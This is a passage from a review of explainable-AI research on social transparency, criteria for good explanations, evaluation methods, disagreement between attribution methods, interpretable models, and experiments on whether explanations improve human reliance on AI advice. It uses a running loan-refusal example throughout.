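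The Berkman Klein Center's *Seamful XAI* (2024), a short notice about the work on seams, quotes a more general defence: "Acknowledging AI is imperfect does not entail that we give up". This is a reply to people who demand perfection, but it doesn't address the charge that some explanations mislead people. Answering that charge requires evidence about particular methods.

Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanation for end users with verification, in which the public relies on experts to test a system's outputs against known results and certify it. They compare this to acetaminophen, which people take safely although scientists do not fully understand how it works. A loan officer could learn from certification how often people with a given score repay, but not whether to make an exception for someone who was in hospital. Notes from the officer's colleagues could help with that decision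 and give the experts cases to examine. Afroogh and colleagues may be closer to social transparency than their critique suggests, since they also propose participatory design and collaborative sense-making, which come from the same research on human-computer interaction.

### Explanation as communication

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding*, start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory that society consists of communication. In this theory, information never passes directly between systems, and each system constructs its own picture of what it observes. For instance, a refused loan is legal or illegal in the legal system, but a risk avoided or a profit lost in the economy.

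An explanation is then an observation of an observation. The lender's formula observes the applicant through three numbers, the explanation describes how the formula did so, and the officer interprets that description. Something is lost at each step because every observer has to simplify. Keenan and Sokol treat the sociotechnical gap as the distinction between social and technical systems, so in their view it cannot be closed. Designers can only build reliable links between the two, much as a contract links legal duties to payments.

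This challenges the 4W because a comment does not simply transfer a colleague's knowledge. Someone who writes "Both missed payments were during a hospital stay" may mean that the applicant is a good risk, but a compliance officer may see health data in the wrong file, and a new employee may conclude that overriding the score is generally fine. Keenan and Sokol want explanations to be a two-way exchange in which people can ask follow-up questions. A written record alone doesn't allow this, which is a good reason to include the writer's name or some other way to reach them.

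The theory is less useful for deciding whether a comment is true. Keenan and Sokol say that communication can succeed without perfect understanding, as long as the recipient can accept or reject the information with enough confidence. Communication could therefore succeed even if an officer confidently accepted a colleague's mistake.

### What the public can see

The 4W lets colleagues see one another's decisions, but the refused applicant may see nothing. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) are concerned with people in this position, such as residents whose benefits or parking fines depend on an AI system. They argue that most work on explanation is too technical for the public, covers only the inside of the model, and gives people no way to change anything. Social transparency covers more than the model and gives employees a way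 to change things, but it does not by itself give the public any means to act.

Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful if it is technically possible to produce, connects to people's lives and supports action. They draw on an older distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, where the audience can use it. A city that published every officer's comment on every parking fine could still be only nominally transparent, because few residents could find the comments that mattered to them.

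One of their examples is Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform kept these workers apart, so they could not warn one another about bad clients. Turkopticon let them share information about how clients behaved, which helped them act together to get better work. As in social transparency, people learn from their peers' experience, but here workers are monitoring clients who have more power than they do.

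A lender could move in this direction by telling applicants how often officers override the formula and what kinds of reasons they accept. An applicant who learned that the lender had made exceptions for illness would know what evidence to send. The lender would have to remove personal details and combine similar cases, and some applicants might invent an illness. But the 4W aren't limited to employees, so this objection is a reason to widen the audience for social transparency rather than abandon it.

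### Explanation or record of practice?

Social transparency counts as explanation under Ehsan and colleagues' broad definition, but the same note can serve different purposes. A note about the hospital stay explains why an officer approved the loan despite a score of 1. For a second officer assessing a new applicant, that note is a precedent, which may or may not apply.

If the note counts as an explanation, it has to be faithful, and people do not always report their own reasons accurately. Afroogh and colleagues mention someone who says they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause was which hand they favour. An officer who approved a loan in a hurry may likewise record a more respectable reason, especially if auditors will read it. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that a new way to produce a familiar kind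 of explanation, such as a counterfactual, may need only technical checks, but that a new kind needs tests with users. Social transparency would be a new kind, so it would need its own user tests and could not rely on evidence about attributions or counterfactuals.

If the note is a record of practice, the first concerns are whether the records are accurate and which cases they include. Kuro's sellers used the first spreadsheet only for borderline recommendations, where colleagues' advice is most useful, so anyone who used it to estimate how often Kuro was right would be misled. A lender that kept such records would still have to explain the formula to its officers, because the notes show how people treat a score of 1 but not how the applicant got it.

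## What makes an explanation good?

People judge explanations by at least four standards: whether they are faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives them, useful for a task such as finding an error, and close to the way people normally explain things to each other. These standards often conflict. For example, a list of three hundred weights is faithful to a large linear formula but too long for anyone to understand, while a one-sentence reason can be easy to understand even if it is false.

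Faithfulness alone cannot determine which explanation to give. In the refused loan example, income had no weight in the attribution for the refusal, yet a higher income would have reversed the decision. Both statements are faithful to the formula, but they make different comparisons, and the choice between them depends on which comparison the applicant cares about.

Testing for faithfulness doesn't settle the matter either. A common test changes an input and checks whether the output changes. If a researcher replaces the applicant's income with the average, which is also 40,000, the score stays the same, which supports the attribution. If the researcher raises the income to 50,000, the lender approves the loan, which supports the counterfactual. Each test makes the same comparison as the explanation it supports. *Position*, the 2026 paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, describes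 the same problem with saliency maps, where a method can pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others.

### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thinks most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what helps everyone else. He highlights four findings.

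**Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. People often leave the foil unstated, so the listener has to guess it.

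Miller describes Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of contrasts, which accounts for the two loan explanations. The counterfactual answers the type of question that contrasts two properties of the same object, as in "Why did the lender refuse me instead of approving me?" The attribution answers the type that contrasts two objects, as in "Why did I score 1 when the average applicant scores 6?" A third type contrasts two times. An applicant who got a loan last year but not this year would need an attribution that used last year's application as the reference.

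**Explanations are selected.** People rarely give every cause of an event. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long but contained over 20 events and 30 causes. People explaining such an accident mention one or two causes, and they tend to choose ones that are unusual, recent or intentional. For example, the space shuttle Challenger's explosion in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere. The seals are the better explanation because faulty seals are unusual, while oxygen is present at every launch.

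**Probabilities matter less than causes.** Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam. Being told that most students scored about 50% would not satisfy the student, who wants to know what caused the mark. An applicant would probably be just as dissatisfied to hear that the lender refuses most people with two missed payments. Miller still thinks truth matters, but argues that the most probable cause is not always the best explanation.

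**Explanations are social.** They are part of a conversation, in which a considerate speaker says only what is relevant and leaves out what the listener already knows. As people learn how a system behaves, fewer of its outputs surprise them, so an interface that explains every output could become distracting.

Most of this evidence concerns how people explain everyday events and one another's behaviour. People plausibly expect the same kind of explanation from an AI system, but Miller had few direct tests of that. He knew of no study in explainable AI that had used people's cognitive biases to choose among causes. Van Bouwel and Weber also dispute the claim about contrast, because they think some questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil.

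### Selection against completeness

The contributions in the loan attribution add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the average. If the lender followed Miller's findings and mentioned only the missed payments, the explanation would be shorter and probably clearer. But it would no longer account for the whole difference, and the applicant would not learn that their low debt had helped.

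Selection can also remove the most useful part of an explanation. A person would naturally mention the two missed payments because they are unusual, and leave out the income of 40,000 because it is ordinary. Yet the applicant might still be able to change their income, but not the missed payments.

Miller reports an experiment on this trade-off by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both sound and complete, but these took the most effort. Complete but partly wrong explanations improved understanding more than sound but incomplete ones, though they reduced trust. People liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The researchers derived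 three rules: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm the user. Miller notes that the third conflicts with the other two.

The result doesn't fit well with the view that people want only one or two causes. But the participants had to say why the system recommended each song, and a fuller explanation helps with that task. An applicant who wants to know whether to reapply may be satisfied with a less complete one.

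Copying human habits is also risky because people sometimes prefer a worse explanation. Lombrozo had people read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many chose the single disease even when they had information that made the combination more likely. Miller suggests that if the aim is to win trust and get people to act in a positive way, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That is hard to accept when the explanation comes from a lender, which benefits when refused applicants are convinced and don't appeal.

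### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into levels by how closely they resemble real use. The table adds an invented test for the lender to each level.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Test for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts or intended users | Real | Loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation |
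| Human-grounded | Lay people | Simplified | Volunteers read the explanation and predict what the formula will decide about a slightly different applicant |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A calculation | Software counts the inputs in the explanation, or changes them and checks the score |

According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), the top level in medicine is to have doctors diagnose patients with the system's help and compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.

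Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, describe the levels as approximations that require progressively fewer resources. They point out that both the task and the measure of whether an explanation meets people's needs become less realistic at lower levels. The volunteers in the table work on a simplified task, but researchers at least observe whether they understood. When researchers count inputs instead, they only assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand.

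*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, collects several arguments against relying on user studies to evaluate explanations. These studies take time and money, and other researchers can rarely replicate them. They also favour simple explanations that match what people expected, which may penalise a method that accurately reports something strange. For example, LIME's explanation with the word "Posting" looked absurd because the classifier did rely on that word, so someone judging by appearance would have blamed LIME instead of the classifier.

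An explanation can look convincing without showing what the model used. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others, who showed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image. Such a map of a bird will highlight the bird's outline even if the model relied on something else. Nauta and colleagues therefore separate plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks, from correctness, their word for faithfulness to the model.

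Doshi-Velez and Kim thought calculated measures were most appropriate after user studies had shown that people can understand that type of model or explanation. Few researchers have worked in that order. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences from 2014 to 2020. They found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing pictures, and one in five included an evaluation with users.

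### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues also divided quality into 12 properties, which they call the Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, by Sokol and Vogt, lists them in three groups. The questions below apply them to the refused loan.

| Group | Property | Question about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Does it match the formula? |
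| Content | Completeness | How much of the formula's behaviour does it cover? |
| Content | Consistency | Does the method give the same answer when someone runs it again? |
| Content | Continuity | Do nearly identical applicants get similar explanations? |
| Content | Contrastivity | Does it show why the result was a refusal and not an approval? |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Are the inputs it mentions, and the links between them, simple? |
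| Presentation | Compactness | How short is it? |
| Presentation | Compositionality | Is its format clear and well organised? |
| Presentation | Confidence | Does it indicate how certain the result is? |
| Recipient | Context | Does it suit this applicant's needs? |
| Recipient | Coherence | Does it fit what the applicant already knows and believes? |
| Recipient | Controllability | Can the applicant adjust it or ask for more? |

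The list covers both faithfulness and Miller's findings but gives no rule for trading one against the other. Completeness conflicts with compactness. Correctness can also conflict with coherence, because an applicant who wrongly believes that lenders care only about income will find a correct explanation incoherent. Liao and Xiao mention a survey of experts and users that examined how the importance of about a dozen such criteria varies between uses, so a single overall score would probably hide more than it showed.

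Researchers still use the Co-12. For example, *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, measures completeness partly with deletion and preservation checks. A deletion check removes what the explanation says is important and tests whether the output changes. A preservation check keeps only what the explanation says is important and tests whether the output stays the same. For the refused applicant, the explanation "two missed payments" passes both checks. With no missed payments, the score would be 7, an approval. With the two missed payments but average income and debt, the score would be 0, still a refusal.

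*EXCODER* measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree. This is convenient because it needs no participants, but it is very different from testing whether an explanation fits someone's beliefs, so two studies could both report good coherence and use "coherence" for quite different things.

### Correct explanations and effective ones

According to Sokol and Vogt, a good explanation is technically correct and delivered in a way that works for the person who receives it. A correct explanation is wasted effort if the delivery doesn't work, but an incorrect one that is delivered effectively is dangerous because people will believe it.

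They recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately, as software engineers do. For LIME, an analyst could calculate whether the surrogate's weights match the model's behavior near the case being explained, then test whether users understand a bar chart of those weights. If an applicant misunderstood the explanation, the lender could tell from these separate tests, but not from a single test of the whole system, whether to repair the calculation or the chart.

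Asking people whether they understood an explanation is an unreliable way to measure its effectiveness, because it can leave them falsely believing that they did. Sokol and Vogt cite a 1978 experiment at a photocopier in which the "explanation" for a request had an effect even though it contained no real information. Better measures include quizzing people about the model's errors or asking them to predict its decisions.

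The division is not entirely clean, because whether an explanation counts as correct can depend on what someone wants to know. Sokol and Vogt's own example is an underground map, which distorts distances and directions but works very well for planning a journey. The map is right about the order of stations and wrong about how far apart they are. Similarly, the technical check can confirm that each loan explanation is right about its own comparison, but someone still has to decide which comparison the applicant needs.

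### When methods disagree

People who build models often run several explanation methods on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree.

Almost all of the data scientists interviewed (24) thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They judged disagreement instead by whether the methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same direction of effect. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

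Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* share:

feature agreement = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| ÷ *k*

LIME and SHAP can disagree even on the lender's formula. LIME's top two features would be missed payments and income, while SHAP's would be missed payments and debt. They share one feature out of two, an agreement of 0.5. They also give debt opposite signs, because LIME measures the effect of owing more, while SHAP measures how much this applicant gains by owing less than average.

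Both methods worked correctly here, so explanations can disagree simply because the methods measure different things. But a data scientist who sees two conflicting charts can't tell whether this is the reason or whether one of the methods has failed.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several types of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Because every pair conflicted, the 86% does not measure how often people encounter disagreement.

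One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This might spare people some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A lender could also end up choosing a model partly because its explanations matched.

### The case for models that need no explaining

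Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining black box models when the stakes are high, because doing so is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Rudin says people should instead build models that are understandable in the first place, and gives possible examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

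*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that the field grew up around low-stakes problems such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error matters little. Most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they don't know what they would lose by using one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It adds that this rule would probably leave few black boxes in high-stakes use, if any. That seems right, because it is very hard to prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists.

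If people can read the formula that produces the decision, nobody has to ask whether a separate explanation matches it. This is a clear advantage of the proposal, but there are several objections.

- **Accuracy.** Krishna and colleagues say that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. Rudin's rule allows for this, but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the complex model.
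- **Availability.** *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, prefers interpretable models only where they are feasible, which rules out large language models for now.
- **Understanding.** Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting errors. Sokol and Vogt cite evidence that people found the wording of linear models confusing, and that drawings of decision trees misled them into thinking the first question was always the most important.

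The last reply is the strongest objection to the idea that an interpretable model needs no explaining. The lender's formula is about as simple as a model can be, yet it still left the applicant with two true accounts of how much income mattered that seemed to conflict. Rudin's approach addresses faithfulness, but someone still has to choose what to tell the applicant and check that they understood it. The case for starting with an interpretable model is still strong for loans, because a short formula may predict their outcomes quite well.

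### Foundations before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve or how to tell whether it succeeds. Their evidence is a survey of papers and a survey of people.

The first covers 617 papers from three leading conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Moshkovitz and colleagues date the papers to 2023 and 2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

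| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new explanation method | 77% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation measure | 17% |
| Gives a formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of around 12% would hardly affect the conclusion that most papers propose methods, but it is as large as the reported shares for definitions and user studies, which makes those shares less certain. The survey also counted claims without judging their quality, and it left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

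About half the papers claimed to focus mainly on models that are interpretable by construction, twice as many as claimed to focus on post hoc explanation. Rudin's preference for such models is evidently not a fringe position among researchers, although the models these papers call interpretable may not meet Rudin's standard.

In the other survey, 34 people who had used post hoc methods described a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common class of method, used by 70.6%, but respondents named 16 different techniques within it. They mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users.

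Respondents' checks were often weak. The most common, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Another 14.7% did no checks and assumed the explanation was correct because it matched their expectations. Still, about three-quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among people who misused the tools. The sample is also small, and 70.6% of it worked in academia, so the results are weak evidence about practice in companies.

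The researchers reported separately on nine further respondents who used only interpretable models. Seven said the models had helped significantly, compared with 44.1% of the main group. Yet three of the nine also did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, but their answers fit the view that an interpretable model removes only some of the difficulties.

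Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal, including two about current methods. One is that these methods may be so flawed that abandoning them would be better than building theory around them. They reply that "foundations" means clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones. The other is that quick, informal methods help people now. They accept this and do not want research on methods to stop, but think sound principles would save more effort in the long run.

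The most serious objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. The reply is that anyone could see whether a deep learning model's predictions had improved, whereas explainable AI has no such clear signal of success. This is persuasive, but it supports work on measurement more than work on definitions, because researchers might agree that an explanation had helped officers catch errors without agreeing on what an explanation is.

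For measurement, they propose treating properties such as stability or brevity as hypotheses. Researchers would first test whether a property helps people with a particular task, and only then use it as a substitute for testing with people. The lender could show applicants either the attribution or the counterfactual, and note who spots a wrongly recorded missed payment and who picks a change that would lead to approval.

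## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

On average, adding an explanation to AI advice improves people's decisions very slightly, if at all. The advice itself makes a much bigger difference. Explanations clearly helped in a few experiments, mostly where people could use them to check the AI's answer. In other experiments, they made people more willing to accept bad advice.

### Appropriate reliance

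Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from underreliance, which is rejecting right advice.

Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as the willingness or intention to rely on a system. People can rely on a system they distrust. For example, a loan officer who distrusts a model may still follow its scores because every override means extra paperwork. Satisfaction (how much people like an explanation) and confidence (how sure they are of their own decision) differ from both trust and reliance, and both can rise while decisions get worse.

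Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model, and the advice later proves right for 70 and wrong for 30.

| Model's advice | Officer's response | Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Followed | Correct decision | 50 | 60 |
| Right | Overridden | Underreliance | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Followed | Overreliance | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong | Overridden | Correct decision | 20 | 10 |

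With explanations, the officer agrees with the model 80 times instead of 60. Ten of the additional recommendations they accept are right and ten are wrong, so they still make 70 correct decisions. A lender that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved the officer's decisions.

The accuracy of people's decisions can also be misleading. If the model were right 90 times out of 100, an officer who followed it blindly would be right 90 times too. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that when an AI is more accurate than people, it is unclear whether an explanation has improved people's understanding or just encouraged blind trust. Experiments on reliance therefore often use an AI that is about as accurate as the participants.

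Agreement also doesn't show that the advice had any effect, since the officer might have made the same decision alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, dealt with this by recording people's answers before and after they saw the advice. They then used two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

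relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both. The drawback is that answering first can change how people respond to advice, as it did for the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Its results are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

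| Comparison | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no AI support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, with only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 0.52 would be a gain of about eight points and 0.09 a gain of just over one. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest benefits. Risk of bias here means weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported a study, such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups. According to Haag, the earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues also found a small effect of explanations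 over advice alone, but it was not statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with advice alone, the pooled effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions was statistically significant, and the three types did not differ significantly from one another.

Haag emphasises how much the results vary, but without five unusual comparisons out of the 68, the average was 0.10 and the results varied little more than they would by chance. This suggests explanations usually make little difference and occasionally make a large one.

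The meta-analysis covers only classification tasks scored by accuracy, so it doesn't show whether explanations save time or help people learn. It also provides little evidence about people who receive decisions rather than make them, such as the refused applicant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in a larger meta-analysis that covers generative AI. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. In a decision task, people who followed the AI only when it was right would do at least as well as the better of the two, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

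Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI provided an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the comparison was not between the same AI with and without explanations. The systems that provided them may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

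### Examples that made people follow bad advice

Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs and gave them a reference picture of each species. The AI was right about seven of the 12, roughly as often as people in the pilot studies. Participants saw its advice alone, with SHAP highlights on the photograph, with the two most similar training images, or with both kinds of explanation.

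| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Every group improved after seeing the advice, but there was no evidence that any kind of explanation worked better than advice alone. People who saw examples (with or without highlights) were more likely than people who saw only highlights to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. They were also less likely than people without explanations to stick with their own right answer when the AI was wrong. Like the explanations in the loan table, the examples seem to have made both good and bad advice more persuasive.

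In a second task, participants guessed the AI's answer for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with good highlights. So an explanation can help people predict an AI's answer without helping them notice that the answer is wrong. Casolin and colleagues accept that the guessing task may not measure real understanding, because participants could recognise the species in the examples without knowing why the AI had chosen it.

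Casolin and colleagues tested only one method of producing highlights and one of finding examples, and they chose their statistical comparisons after seeing the data. Participants already had reference pictures, so they may not have learned much from two more photographs of birds.

### Mazes where the explanation made checking easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the risk of being wrong. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking. They argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people too little effort. For example, when someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's written explanation takes some effort, as does reading the passage itself.

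Five experiments with 731 people in total tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's proposed route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

- **Difficulty.** The line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, where finding the way without help was hard. An exploratory analysis also found that people with the line were more accurate in the large mazes.
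- **Ease of checking.** Some participants got the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a line. They relied too much on the AI more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

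The paper reports effect sizes as coefficients from a statistical model, not percentages. In large mazes, the highlighted line reduced overreliance by 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The reduction appeared again in the experiment on rewards, which had 114 new participants, with an estimate of 2.47.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a highlighted route is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. Anyone who follows the line to an exit without crossing a wall knows the AI is right. A loan officer can check that −6 for missed payments matches the lender's formula, but that doesn't show whether the applicant would repay the loan. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which real explanation methods cannot guarantee.

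Experts can sometimes do a similar check on real tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), researchers gave domain experts AI advice with or without heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps, possibly because experts could check whether anything in the marked area justified the AI's answer. The task is much closer to ordinary work than a maze, and the effect is far larger than Haag's average.

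### Explanations and evidence

Warren and colleagues tested explanations from a language model on 208 online workers. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with the AI's verdict and level of certainty. The AI was right about half of them. Participants could use its verdict or do more research.

One group also read an explanation of the AI's verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

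People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People either used a right verdict or declined a wrong one 68% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 70% with explanations of the uncertainty and 69% with neither. They still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the sentence alone, so these ratings were a poor measure of how well they decided.

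Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Explanations partly replaced reading the documents, since 83% of the people who received no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Reading less could save time when an explanation is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, people could be less likely to open the document that would let them spot the error.

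People who used the explanations more tended to report more trust in the AI (a correlation of 0.26), while people who used the documents more tended to report less (−0.29). Both correlations are weak, and neither shows what caused what. Distrust may lead people to open the documents, as with one participant who "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", or the documents may reveal the AI's mistakes and so reduce trust.

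In the paper, trust in the AI correlated positively with following its advice across all participants (0.425) but negatively within each of the three groups. These figures are hard to reconcile because the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the AI, and some of the figures may be wrong.

The experiment also had no group without access to the documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. Warren and colleagues believe the documents helped people judge the AI critically, and participants' comments support this.

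### Why the results differ

Whether explanations help depends a good deal on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the documents opened beside the claim, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The highlighted route and the written directions contained the same information, but only the highlighted route made checking easy enough to reduce overreliance.

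Task difficulty matters mainly because it changes how much effort an explanation saves. An officer who can assess a simple application in a minute gains little from an attribution that takes a minute to read. But a difficult task doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. In the bird experiment, people who were already good at the task seemed to do worse with an explanation than without one when the photographs were blurry or badly lit, though the difference was not statistically significant.

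Explanations should also help more when they give people useful information they don't already have, such as the route through a large maze or a document that contradicts the AI's verdict.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. The manufacturing experts benefited greatly from heat maps, but Casolin and colleagues cite a study by Morrison and colleagues in which convincing examples that accompanied wrong advice misled bird experts more easily than other people. Expertise may help more when an explanation points to something a person can inspect than when it only makes an answer look plausible. Many experiments use online workers instead of experts, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that these workers generally benefited less from AI than other participants. If rewards matter as much as the maze experiments suggest, low-stakes experiments may also exaggerate how often professionals would accept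 advice without checking it.

Haag explains the results by cognitive fit, the idea that information helps when its form suits the task. A counterfactual explanation might help someone plan a new loan application but only slow down an officer who needs a quick yes or no. Cognitive fit could explain why no type of explanation did best overall. However, the meta-analysis doesn't test this idea, because Haag did not measure fit in any of the studies.

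*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences among explanations depended on the person, the setting and the mental effort involved. Participants read scenarios, including one about a 67-year-old retiree whose bank refuses her a loan for home renovations, and rated six styles of explanation. Some styles were complete, and others made a comparison with another person, a past situation or a hypothetical change. Explanations that contrasted the outcome with an alternative were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular, despite Miller's argument that people naturally explain things this way. These ratings are useful to a lender writing refusal letters, but they don't show which style would help a loan officer reject bad advice.

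Most of these reasons come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways at once. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied difficulty, ease of checking and reward, so the evidence for those three is the strongest, although it comes from maze-solving tasks. The roles of expertise and new information are less certain.

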